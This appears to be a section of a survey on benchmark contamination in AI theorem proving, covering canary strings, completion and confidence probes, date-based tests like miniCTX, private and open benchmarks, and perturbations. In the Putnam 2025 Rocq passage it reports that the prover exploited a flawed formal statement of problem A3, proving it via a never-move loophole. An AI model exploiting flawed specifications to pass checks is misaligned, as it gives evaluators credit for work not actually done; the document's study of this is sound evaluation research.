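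Developers who control the whole training process sometimes also filter only part of the data. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its Olmo models, removed benchmark problems, including those from MATH, from the later stages of Olmo 3's training but not from pretraining. Anand searched the full corpus of the previous Olmo version for passages from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Of the 346 problems long enough for the test, 183 (53%) had a 15-word passage in the corpus, while only 8% had one in a large collection of general web text. Most of the exposure thus came from specialized mathematical data, the kind that Olmo 3's developers did filter. This is less reassuring for provers built on another company's model, because that company may also have used mathematical data in the part of training that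 outsiders cannot search.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) proposes starting two training runs from the same base model and keeping them identical except that one includes test material. Comparing the results shows the effect of the added exposure, but it does not show that the base model was clean. Proving that would require material newer than the base model or provably absent from its training data.

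### Canary strings

A *canary string* is a long random code that a benchmark's creators put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and drop any file that contains it. Outsiders without access to that data have to look for signs of contamination in the benchmark itself or in the model's behavior. For example, if a model can reproduce the code, its training data probably included a file that contains it.

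In the same discussion, Rute called canary strings good "but likely not enough." They help remove only copies of the file that still contain the string. Someone who copies a single Lean statement into another project usually leaves the string behind, and a textbook solution posted years before the benchmark never had one. Canary strings also work only if developers choose to search for them.

### Asking a model to finish a problem

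Another method gives a model the beginning of a test problem and checks whether it can write the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a version that shows the model, for example, the first 60% of the text, then measures how often the continuation matches the original exactly and how much the two overlap. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly but almost none of the problems newer than the model, which is strong evidence that it had memorized much of the test set.

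Anand tested how reliable this method is, using seven open models and 60 recent problems from the AIME, an American school contest. Half of the problems were newer than every model. Given 40% or 60% of a problem's text, no model completed any problem exactly. Given 80%, the models completed 8.6% exactly, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n". For one Qwen model on MATH-500, a looser measure based on overlap flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left to complete, but 5.5% of those with at least 25.

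The method can also miss contamination. Anand tested two models that DeepSeek had built by training Qwen2.5-Math models further. Both showed almost no sign of model-specific recall, although one was built from the base model with the 54.6% rate. Further training may have removed the memory, or only the tendency to recite it. Provers also undergo heavy further training, so a clean result for a prover is weak evidence that its base model is uncontaminated.

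### Measuring a model's confidence

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use a test that requires no writing. It is called CoDeC, and it measures how probable a model finds each word of a test problem. The researchers do this twice, once for the problem alone and once with another problem from the same benchmark placed in front of it. An unfamiliar model usually benefits from the extra problem, because it shows what to expect. A model that has trained on the benchmark has little to learn from it, and the extra text can disrupt a memorized sequence. The score is the share of problems that become less probable:

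score = (problems with lower average log-probability after the addition) / (all problems).

On models with public training data, material the model had trained on typically scored above 80%, and other material typically scored below 60%. The test separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly. Zawalski and colleagues also recommend comparing several models, since a diverse dataset can score fairly high even if the model never trained on it.

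Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, applied the contamination test CoDeC to MATH. Qwen3-4B had a contamination score of 45.9%, against 14.9% for Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates the benchmark. Falcon3-3B scored highest, at 70.8%. Senatorov and colleagues concluded that models could solve much of the test set by recall.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The 45.9% score is below the level that Zawalski and colleagues consider a warning sign by itself. The gap between this score and Pythia's is suspicious, but training on similar contest problems also raises the score, and Pythia is smaller and older. The score also does not measure whether a model can recall a solution. When Zawalski and colleagues tested the statements and solutions of MATH-500 separately, several models scored high on the statements, but all scored fairly low on the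 solutions.

### Probes on formal statements

Neither group tested a Lean, Rocq or Isabelle benchmark, and CoDeC may work badly on these benchmarks. Zawalski and colleagues found that added labels and other shared formatting lower the score even for data a model has trained on, because the extra example then helps the model with the format. Lean statements share a lot of format, including keywords, hypothesis labels and naming patterns, so a leaked benchmark could score low. The test also needs the model's word probabilities, which companies often do not provide for commercial models.

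Completion tests have a different problem with Lean. The first 33 of the invented theorem's 56 tokens contain the first equation and the left side of the second. Given those, a model that had never seen the theorem could guess the rest of the pattern except for the numbers 11, 15 and 9, and so get 20 of the remaining 23 tokens (87%) right. A token-overlap test could count this as recall, but an exact-match test would not.

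The closest published tests ask models to recover missing text from specifications or research material. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking hardware designs, hides two passages in each of 60 expert-written specifications. GPT-6 Astra restored 3.3% of the 120 passages exactly, which suggests it had not memorized the specifications. *FormalTCS* (2026), a Lean benchmark in theoretical computer science, interprets a similar result as a sign of relatively low risk, not proof that the model never saw the material, since a model may fail to reproduce text from its training data.

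## Tests built from theorems newer than the model

A *date-based split* tests a model only on theorems first published after its *training cutoff*, the date after which no text entered its training data. The training data cannot contain a proof that nobody had published, so there is no need to search it or the model's output for traces of the benchmark, as filters and completion tests do. RLM25 and the 2021 test on later mathlib theorems rely on this argument, and miniCTX applies it to proving in several Lean projects. The argument fails if the dates are wrong. Even if they are right, a lower score on new theorems than on old ones suggests that the old score is inflated only if the new theorems are no harder.

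### How miniCTX chooses its theorems

miniCTX contains 762 Lean theorems, half for validation and half for testing. The model receives each theorem with the part of the source file that precedes it, on average about 18,700 tokens of definitions, lemmas, proofs and comments.

A theorem newer than the model can still be surrounded by older code. Hu and colleagues distinguish three degrees of novelty. A lemma added to an old mathlib file has only the weakest, a new proof. A lemma from a project that began after the cutoff has the strongest, because the surrounding code and the whole repository are also new.

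| Source | Test theorems | How Hu and colleagues chose them | Average human proof (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNT, a project on the prime number theorem begun in January 2024 | 85 | Files whose theorems depend most on each other | 3.3 |
| PFR, a project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture begun in November 2023 | 51 | At random | 27.2 |
| PFR, cross-file part | 43 | Files that depend most on other files | 2.7 |
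| mathlib | 50 | Added since March 2024 | 6.1 |
| SciLean, a scientific computing library begun in 2021 | 46 | Added since March 2024 | 1.8 |
| HepLean, a library for high-energy physics | 61 | Files that depend on both their own and other files' definitions | 3.1 |
| HTPI, the Lean code for the textbook *How to Prove It* | 45 | Not stated | 10.7 |

mathlib and SciLean are old and popular enough to be in most training sets, so for these two Hu and colleagues used commits, the dated records of changes to a repository. They kept theorems whose first commit was in March 2024 or later. For mathlib they also restricted themselves to commits that only add theorems. This should exclude most old theorems that look new because somebody renamed or moved them.

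Their extraction tool, NTP-toolkit, takes the address of a Lean repository and writes a record for each theorem, with the statement, the preceding text, the proof, the date of the first commit and the number of definitions and lemmas it uses from the same project. The project has to build without errors on a Lean version that the tool supports. Selecting new test theorems then means sorting and filtering these records.

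Hu and colleagues state that miniCTX includes only theorems created after a cutoff date, but they used theorem dates for only two of the six sources. The PNT and PFR projects are entirely recent, which has the same effect. The paper gives no date for the HTPI code, so those exercises may be in a model's training data.

### Scores with and without the preceding file

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, giving it eight attempts at a whole proof. They also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model on mathlib proofs from 2023. One version receives only the current goal, and the other also receives up to 1,024 tokens of the file. Both versions write one tactic at a time and search among the most promising continuations.

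| Test | GPT-4o, theorem only | GPT-4o with the file | Small model, goal only | Small model with the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 13.5% | not tested | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| PNT | 7.1% | 31.8% | 17.6% | 40.0% |
| PFR | 1.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| PFR, cross-file part | 7.0% | 34.9% | 0% | 44.2% |
| mathlib | 14.0% | 26.0% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| HTPI | 13.3% | 17.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| HepLean | 31.1% | 49.2% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
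| SciLean | 6.5% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 45.7% |
| All of miniCTX | 11.7% | 27.1% | 19.5% | 35.9% |

With the file in its prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on miniCTX was twice its rate on miniF2F, although at least 84 of miniF2F's test problems had published formal proofs. Without the file, the two rates were about equal. The comparison can neither show inflated scores nor rule them out, because the two tests differ in subject, difficulty and how much help the prompt gives.

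Training the small model to use the file raised its score by 16 points on miniCTX and by less than one point on miniF2F, whose problems come with only a few lines of imports and definitions.

Some of the gain comes from proofs in the prompt. In PNT, the lemma `symm` states that swapping the two corners of a rectangle leaves it unchanged, and the next lemma, `symm_re`, has the same one-line proof. Hu and colleagues measured this effect on one file from the PFR project. GPT-4o proved 8% of its theorems with no context, 22% with the preceding definitions and lemma statements, and 34% when the prompt also included the proofs of those lemmas. Using these proofs is legitimate, but it means a model can sometimes prove a theorem that is new to it by copying a proof from a few lines above.

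### What a cutoff date guarantees

The date-based argument depends on when the model's training data ends, which only the developer can confirm. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues point out in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Developers usually train a model further after the main run on web text, and the data for that stage can be newer. Some also publish a "knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model is well informed, which can be earlier than the last training text.

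A gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and the date of the test theorems helps guard against contamination. Gao and colleagues tested their premise search on 69 theorems from changes merged into mathlib more than six months after the knowledge cutoff of their prover, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used 50 of those theorems to test the prover itself.

Theorem dates can also be misleading. A proposed change to mathlib is public during review, so its proof may be online well before the merge date. Lemmas also move between projects. The PFR file in the experiment above is in a folder called `ForMathlib`, which suggests that its contributors meant to move it into mathlib. If they did, its commit date there would be later than the proof's first appearance on GitHub.

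### New Lean proofs of old mathematics

As with contest problems, a theorem can be new to Lean even if its prose proof is old. Mathematicians proved the prime number theorem, the subject of the PNT project, in 1896, and many textbooks contain a proof that a model could recall.

The miniCTX theorems from that project are less exposed to memorization than its name suggests. They come from two files on rectangles in the complex plane and integrals around them. Hardly any textbook would prove that swapping a rectangle's corners changes nothing, so a model has little prose to recall. But old textbooks cover the theory of such integrals, which may help with some of the other lemmas.

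PFR comes closer to being new both as an informal proof and as a Lean formalization. The proof of the conjecture appeared in November 2023, just after GPT-4o's cutoff, and the Lean project began the same month. GPT-4o proved only 5.6% of the PFR theorems when given the file, but this low score isn't good evidence that novelty made them harder, because the human proofs of these theorems average 27 lines, against about 3 in PNT.

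Testers can also supply the informal proof, so that a model gains no advantage from having memorized it. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (Liu, Yu and He, 2026) does this with 84 theorems from a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3, a result known since the eighteenth century. Its system pairs a general model with a Lean prover and repairs failed proofs using Lean's error messages. Given the informal proofs and all the project's lemmas, the system proved 39.3% of the theorems.

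### How quickly the test expires

Hu and colleagues guaranteed the novelty of their mathlib theorems only for models trained before April 2024. That guarantee doesn't cover OpenAI's o4-mini, which has a training cutoff of June 2024, or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has a cutoff of August 2024 (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025, *Test of Time*).

The plan was to update miniCTX regularly. In conference slides from 2025, Hu and colleagues announced miniCTX-v2, made of theorems from after November 2024, and L3 Lab put the *miniCTX-v2* files online in March 2025. It covers mathlib, HepLean and five other projects. The November 2024 date is too early to rule out contamination for some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a cutoff of January 2025. A model with a cutoff of May 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.6, may have been trained on all the theorems and the benchmark files too.

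No third version seems to have followed. In June 2026, the online collection where Hu and colleagues publish their data still listed March 19, 2025 as the date of its last update. miniCTX has therefore not kept ahead of training cutoffs, although NTP-toolkit makes it fairly easy to update.

Researchers still use miniCTX-v2. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues reported these results on it, with 16 attempts per theorem for each single model and about 14 model calls per theorem for their combined system:

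| Project | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson | 44.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| Con-NF | 28.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| FLT | 35.3% | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| Foundation | 52.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| HepLean | 38.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| mathlib | 40.0% | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| Seymour | 72.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Average | 44.2% | 46.7% | 52.9% |

The combined system's gain over its parts is credible, because any recall by the two models would also have helped them when they worked alone. The absolute scores are less certain, because some of the theorems may be older than Gemini's cutoff. The results are sorted by project rather than by date, so readers cannot check whether this affected the scores. *SorryDB* (2026) instead keeps collecting new material, using unfinished proofs from active Lean projects.

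### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

If a model scores lower on problems newer than its cutoff, it may have memorized the older ones, or the newer ones may be harder. Roberts and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a cutoff of September 2021. They used Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Both had published problems for years before the cutoff and continued afterwards.

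In 2023, Horace He informally observed that, among the easiest Codeforces problems, GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 from before 2021 and 0 of 10 recent ones. To follow up, Roberts and colleagues collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the training cutoff and 1,378 from after it. For each problem, they recorded the site's difficulty rating and how often public GitHub repositories mentioned it. They estimated how GPT-4's success varied with difficulty and with GitHub mentions, separately for the older and newer problems.

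On the older Codeforces problems, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. If GPT-4 had a 50% chance of passing a case, this would raise it to 51.1%. On the newer Codeforces problems, the effect was zero. On the older Project Euler problems, the same increase was associated with 47.8% higher odds, enough to raise a 50% chance to 59.6%. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 newer Project Euler problems.

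This is better evidence than a drop in the average score, because harder problems would explain a drop but would not obviously explain why popularity on GitHub helps only before the cutoff. However, new problems have had less time to collect mentions, which makes an effect harder to detect, and no effect can appear where a model solves nothing. GitHub mentions also made no difference when Roberts and colleagues asked the models to recall problem titles, and more mentions went with worse recall of the descriptive tags that Codeforces attaches to its problems.

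The absence of a drop after a model's cutoff is just as hard to interpret. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models with cutoffs inside that period scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of such papers. Three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cutoffs on one set of these questions, and 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on another. So the same kind of source can produce a drop or none, depending on how closely the question follows the published wording.

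This matters for Lean because a formal statement is a rewording of its source. A model that has read the informal proofs of older theorems might score no lower on theorems from after the cutoff, even if those proofs helped it.

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison of this kind for Lean proofs. The 2021 test on later mathlib theorems is the closest, but it had no way to adjust for difficulty. NTP-toolkit records the date of each theorem, so the data are available, and comparing two models with different training cutoffs would help adjust for difficulty. Suppose model A's training data ends in January and model B's in July. Theorems from February to July are new to A but possibly familiar to B, while later theorems are new to both. If A proves 35% of the first group and 30% of the second, the second group is probably harder. If B proves 50% and 40%, it drops 5 points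 more than A, and those 5 points are an estimate of how much its score on the first group is inflated. The estimate assumes that harder theorems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model is much stronger.

### The 2025 Putnam exam in Rocq

Hu and colleagues left open whether date-based tests could work for competitions, which produce only a few problems each year. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Opus 4.6 on the 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam exam, held about seven months after the model's reported training cutoff of May 2025. Unlike most miniCTX theorems, these problems were new in every form, including their English statements and solutions.

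The researchers automatically translated the formal statements into Rocq from existing Lean versions and the English originals. The model worked on an isolated machine without web search, because Lean solutions had been on GitHub since December. It had eight tools for compiling Rocq files, searching libraries, inspecting unfinished proofs and checking that a finished proof matched the original statement. One instance of the model directed 141 others, most of which proved individual lemmas or repaired errors. People stepped in only to restart the system after crashes and usage limits.

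The system proved 10 of the 12 problems in 5,542 lines of Rocq. It solved four within two hours, but another took 46 hours. The whole run used about 1.9 billion tokens and 17.7 hours of active computing, and cost an estimated $1,760. The two unsolved problems used about 800 million tokens, more than any other group of problems.

One of the 10 proofs, for problem A3, was initially of a flawed formal statement. The problem is a game in which the player who cannot move loses, but the formal version allowed a strategy of never moving. The system used this flaw to prove the statement in just over an hour. The researchers later pointed the system to a better Lean formalization by the company Axiom Math, which it translated and proved in about an hour. They don't say whether the file also contained Axiom's Lean proof. If it did, the second proof is not clean evidence, and only nine of the proofs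 are secure.

Even nine long proofs of problems that did not exist at the cutoff are strong evidence that the model can prove new theorems. The result is weaker evidence of how often it would succeed, because 10 successes on 12 problems are compatible with a true success rate from about 52% to 98%.

The experiment also cannot show how much recall inflates scores on older problems. In an earlier run with only the Rocq compiler as a tool, the same model had proved 198 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (81%). That is close to its 10 out of 12 on the Putnam exam, but the miniF2F problems are easier and the system spent far more effort per problem on the Putnam exam. A fair comparison would give the same system an older Putnam exam, with the same tools and budget. Baudart and colleagues have published all their proofs, so the 2025 problems are not a clean test for models trained after publication.

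### Lemmas from new research papers

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) draws on a much larger supply of new mathematics, the preprints that researchers post every week. The models write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose rather than in a formal language, and a language model judges them.

A program collects lemmas from one week's papers. A language model then adds the definitions and assumptions that each lemma needs to make sense by itself, and the benchmark drops lemmas that remain incomplete. Each model gets one attempt per lemma.

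| Papers from | Lemmas tested | Best model | Proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week of August 2025 | about 240 | GPT-5 | 12.3% |
| First week of February 2026 | 358 | GPT-5 | 29.6% |
| Last week of April 2026 | 120 | GPT-5.5 | 40.8% |

In the August batch, DeepSeek-R1 scored 11.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7%, with each model judging its own proofs. Mathematicians reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed that between 67% and 83% were correct, depending on the model. For GPT-5 the figure was 83%, which would lower its August score to about 10%. The later batches have had no such review, and their scores depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.5 accepted 40.8% of its own April proofs, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the same proofs and Gemini 3.1 65.8%.

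Peyronnet and colleagues attribute the rise to rapid progress in the models, but GPT-5 was the best model in both August and February, and its score more than doubled. Unless OpenAI had changed the model behind that name, the rise must have come from easier lemmas in February or from changes to the selection process, such as dropping lemmas that cite an earlier source from February on. GPT-5's scores on two batches of new lemmas thus differed by 17 points, and contamination isn't needed to explain the difference. A drop of that size after a training cutoff could also come entirely from the choice of problems.

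The dates also don't reliably show when a paper first appeared. In a footnote, Peyronnet and colleagues say they use the latest version of each article "regardless of the original submission". A paper that first appeared before a model's cutoff may therefore count as new if its authors revised it later. Checking the date of the first version would fix this, although a lemma in a new paper can still restate a known result without citing it.

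## Tests whose answers are kept private or do not exist

Date-based tests expire because companies keep training models on newer text. In his 2024 forum thread with Poiroux, Jason Rute assumed that benchmarks leak into training data and listed three ways to plan for it. Designers can keep the problems completely hidden, as the contest site Kaggle does. They can use new problems and count the results only for a short time, as miniCTX does. Or they can choose "problems without solutions that exist anywhere."

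Rute also wanted problems that interest Lean users, but not theorems those users plan to formalize, since the finished proofs would then be public. Alex Meiburg replied that these wishes conflict, because he had trouble picturing a new problem that Lean users care about and nobody wants to formalize. He suggested calculations with unusual constants, such as invariants of a particular number field, but warned that a model could memorize a general method and plug in the constants. Most of the tests below use established theorems and keep only part of the answer private.

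### Live Lean Triathlon

Project Numina, a group that builds AI for mathematics, publishes its theorem statements but keeps its proofs private. In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues describe 110 theorems stated in Lean, 93 of them from Wikipedia and a community list of notable theorems. They favored theorems that had no formal proof online. They wrote complete Lean proofs for 41, and the proofs of the other 69 still have gaps. Most of the theorems are well known, so their informal proofs are public.

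A model can attempt each theorem in three modes. One of the theorems is the Banach–Mazur theorem, which states that every separable normed space fits inside the space of continuous functions on [0, 1] with all distances preserved.

- **Bare statement.** The model receives the theorem in Lean and the definitions it needs.
- **Blueprint-guided.** The model also receives a detailed informal proof that experts have checked. Its main job is to translate the proof into Lean.
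- **Sketch-guided.** The model receives Lean statements of the intermediate lemmas without their proofs. For Banach–Mazur, one lemma concerns embedding compact metrizable spaces. The model fills in the proofs and may revise the lemmas.

Comparing the modes gives some information about recall, because a model that has memorized a theorem's informal proof should gain little from reading it again.

Cao and colleagues tested three models on 20 of the theorems. Claude Opus 4.7 proved 8 from the bare statement and 14 with either a sketch or a blueprint, though it needed far more time and money with the blueprint. So on at least six theorems, the guidance provided something that Claude had neither remembered nor worked out alone. With guidance, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude. From the bare statements, it eventually proved more theorems than Claude had proved with sketches, so it did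 not need the sketches. The test cannot show whether it found the arguments itself or remembered them from published proofs. Leanstral, a smaller model, proved very few.

Two details of the setup complicate the comparison. While preparing the benchmark, the researchers ran an AI agent on the informal proofs and rewrote the ones it could not follow, which probably made the blueprints easier for models than ordinary published proofs. In the experiment itself, they blocked web search but told the agent in its prompt that it could ask Google's Gemini for strategic advice and should read a file of hints if there was one. A bare-statement score may therefore partly reflect material Gemini memorized.

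Project Numina's public *LiveLeanTriathlon* repository (2025) leaves out the informal and formal proofs to avoid data leakage, and researchers can request the full version. Omitting them mostly protects the proving test. It does not protect formal translation, another stated purpose of the repository, because the public Lean statements are the answers for that task. The repository's layout also includes a file of supporting lemmas for each theorem. If the public copy includes the lemma statements, a model trained on it could learn the sketch withheld from models in the bare-statement mode.

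Cao and colleagues plan to add 20 statements every six months, which combines Rute's first two options.

### FormalProofBench and ProofBench

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also keeps most of its statements private. Its 200 problems come from textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams. Six experienced Lean users chose the problems and wrote the Lean statements. They looked for problems beyond contest level that could be stated and proved with current mathlib and would challenge a good model of late 2025. At least one other person then reviewed each informal statement, informal proof and Lean statement.

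The developers published the prompt, the testing code and a few sample problems. They call the benchmark uncontaminated because, they reason, their own Lean statements are unlikely to be in training data, but this argument covers only the formal layers. The informal layers are less protected. One sample problem is an exercise from Ravi Vakil's algebraic geometry textbook *The Rising Sea*, and another comes from Amir Dembo's probability lecture notes at Stanford. A model may have read solutions to such exercises.

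Each model receives the problem in English and in Lean and has 40 turns, with up to six tool calls per turn. It can search mathlib, run Lean code and submit a final proof. The search tool matters because some problems depend on theorems only recently added to mathlib. Claude Opus 4.5 proved the most problems, 33.5% of the 200, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports newer models' scores under the name ProofBench and takes them from Vals AI, the company behind FormalProofBench. The two names evidently refer to one project, since the tools, turn limit and Lean version are the same and both have 200 problems. ProofBench's problems are now split into a public and a private half. Cao and colleagues also call the dataset of Ravi and colleagues "ProofBench."

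The scores are not comparable, however. The 2026 paper used all 200 problems, while Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) leaderboard uses only the private 100, in a revised version. No model appears in both tables. On October 29, 2026, selected results were:

| System | Private problems proved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 |
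| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 |
| Aleph Prover | 100% | $9.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | $1.71 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99% | $0.78 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91% | $0.47 |
| Aristotle | 86% | not recorded |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 50% | $0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 16% | $0.14 |

The benchmark's problems are private, but the best systems now score too close to the maximum for it to rank them. Low scores also need careful interpretation. Nearly every proof DeepSeek V4 submitted was correct, but it usually used up its 40 turns without submitting one.

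Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, was the only system that Vals AI could not cut off from the web. It solved all 40 problems on which it did not search the web and 46 of the 60 (77%) on which it did, for a total of 86 out of 100. Aristotle probably searched more often on hard problems, so the lower rate does not mean that searching hurt. The 46 successes are weaker evidence of unaided proving than the other 40, because a search could have found a solution to a textbook exercise.

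Comparing a model's scores on the public and private halves of ProofBench could provide a direct check for contamination. If the halves are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public half has probably learned some of its answers. The leaderboard reports only scores on the private half, so readers cannot make the comparison.

On its page, Vals AI has also identified one of the private problems, an exercise from Robin Hartshorne's algebraic geometry textbook, and summarized the roughly 450 lines of supporting theory that Aristotle built to solve it. The commentary states that no language model had solved the exercise, but the table now shows three Claude models solving every problem, so the commentary probably predates those results. A summary of one exercise cannot explain much of a perfect score, but it shows how describing results can make a private problem public.

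### lean-eval

The Lean community's lean-eval leaderboard keeps nothing private at the start. According to LeanEval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the problems should be hard to formalize but usually not open, and preferably have a public informal solution. They include the Jordan curve theorem and the connectedness of the Mandelbrot set, and LeanEval's *Problems* page gives a source and a proof sketch for many problems. Models may use an informal proof they have memorized, because the difficulty lies in writing a formal proof that, in most cases, nobody has yet written in Lean.

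Solvers run their own systems and submit finished proofs. On LeanEval's *Submit* page, they specify one problem and the exact version of the code to check. LeanEval copies only their proof files into a clean copy of the problem, so they cannot change the statement. A program called comparator then checks the proof, but it does not check how much human help the system had.

An earlier version of the LeanEval leaderboard covered 112 problems, and ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 solved (40%). The current page shows a total of 304, apparently the number of problems. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover leads with 264, or about 87% if that reading is right. At least 264 problems therefore have an accepted proof, and other solvers may have proved some of the rest.

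By default, LeanEval publishes an accepted proof two months after acceptance. Solvers who work in a private repository may choose to withhold theirs, although the leaderboard still shows the result. Once a problem's Lean proof is public, the problem is open to ordinary contamination. Suppose system A solves a problem in February and its proof goes online in April. If system B solves it in June using a model trained on text up to May, B's training data may include A's proof. Both systems get one point. A's success is good evidence that it can write a new formal proof, while B's could be recall or, if B can search the web, retrieval.

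The leaderboard would be more informative if it separated solves made before the first public proof from those made after. Dates alone would not settle every case, because a proof can also appear elsewhere. A problem can also become trivial when its theorem enters a library, and according to LeanEval's *Lean Eval* guide, solutions may import three outside Lean libraries as well as mathlib. LeanEval never removes a solve, according to the guide to its *lean-eval-leaderboard* repository, so totals cannot fall.

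The organizers usually dropped a problem if Aristotle could solve it with a single query, and they acknowledge that this puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard.

### Open conjectures

Rute's third option removes the informal proof too. If a problem is truly open, no training text can contain its solution. The main collection of open conjectures stated in Lean is Formal Conjectures, which Google DeepMind started in 2025. It includes many of the problems posed by Paul Erdős.

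AI systems now solve some open problems with formal proofs. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), five leading journals had accepted articles based on proofs from Axiom's system by May 2026. The system translates a problem into Lean and proves it, and mathematicians then write the explanation. Some of the problems it received were open.

A problem labeled "open" may already have a published solution, however. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, marks a problem "open" when he knows of no solution. He replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about.

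A larger check had a similar result. In early 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported running Gemini on 700 Erdős problems marked open. They resolved 13, eight by finding solutions already in the literature and only five with apparently new ones. These figures are for one system, and AI has solved many more open problems since. A model can also reproduce an obscure published argument without citing it, and its users may not notice.

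*OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a collection of research problems with Lean statements for 1,946 problems. It treats "solved" labels as claims made on a particular date. When a submitted proof passes its checks, the collection attaches a record of the check but does not change the problem's status. Its separate benchmark has 200 Lean statements, including some for problems that people have since solved. To confirm that the statements were faithful, *OpenFrontiers* proved 50 solved items from public Lean proofs or by recomputing certificates. Some of the answers are therefore already public and may be in a recent model's training data.

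### What these tests cost

Hidden problems are hard to audit. Outsiders found many of the faulty statements in miniF2F and ProofNet because anyone could read them, whereas only the owner and people the owner trusts can inspect a private set. Publishing the statements and hiding the proofs lets outsiders check the statements. Project Numina, for example, thanks Kim Morrison and Kevin Buzzard for finding errors in its statements. Owners of fully private sets can run the checkers released by Ammanamanchi and colleagues without revealing a problem to anyone, but these checkers often miss a statement that is true but means something different from the textbook exercise.

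AI reviewers can fill part of that gap. For *OpenFrontiers*, one reviewer compared each statement with its source clause by clause, and another tried to prove or refute it by exploiting loopholes in the formalization. After repairs to 22 of the 200 statements, 139 passed both reviews and the other 61 had only minor problems. A test's owner could run the same reviews in private, but outsiders would still have to trust the owner's report.

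Grading mistakes also affect scores. An earlier version of the ProofBench grader rejected proofs that used `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code as well as the kernel. Vals AI dropped this rule because its instructions had never forbidden the tactic, and seven models had each lost credit for one problem under the rule.

Trust is also an issue when a company that builds models pays for the test. In January 2025, in the Lean forum thread *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), Lars Ericson pointed out that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and received early access to its data. He proposed that forum members build benchmarks free of nondisclosure agreements. Open benchmarks would solve the trust problem but bring back the risk of contamination.

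Testing a commercial model also exposes the problems to its developer. Ravi and colleagues used each developer's own service, so six companies received the problem statements. When a model succeeds, the developer's logs may also contain a proof that Lean has accepted. If the company trains its next model on those logs, the benchmark is no longer private for that model. There is no public evidence that any company has done this with ProofBench, and a high score does not seem to require it, since Aleph Prover proved 99 of the 100 private problems in its first run. Benchmark owners can reduce this risk by adding new problems regularly and giving most weight to a company's first result on each one. They can also test open-weight models on their own computers without exposing the problems.

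Open conjectures avoid these problems but give little information about systems that cannot solve them. Two provers that fail both score zero, even if one came much closer, and a conjecture may be false or impossible to prove. A large collection helps because the number of problems solved can rank systems, although that number depends heavily on how many easy, neglected problems the collection contains.

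The small proving-ground leaderboard gives partial credit on problems with known proofs for each part that Lean accepts. On open conjectures, it gives no partial score and instead lists *verified reductions*, which are checked proofs that the conjecture follows from simpler unproved lemmas. Claude Opus, for example, has two. Reductions are real results, but a list of them does not rank systems well, because a reduction may replace a conjecture with a lemma that is just as hard. Theorems with a known informal proof but no formal one, as in lean-eval, are more useful for comparing systems, because any theorem a system fails to prove is known to be provable.

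## Rewritten versions of miniF2F and other known problems

Instead of keeping a test private, which takes constant effort, designers can change the form of a public problem. A controlled change of this kind is called a *perturbation*. A prover that recites a memorized Lean proof will often fail on the changed statement, whereas a prover that worked out the original should be able to solve the new version too. The method needs no secrecy and no access to training data. However, a lower score on the changed problems may not be due to memorization, because the changes may make the problems harder or even false, and models can be sensitive to wording even in problems they have never seen.

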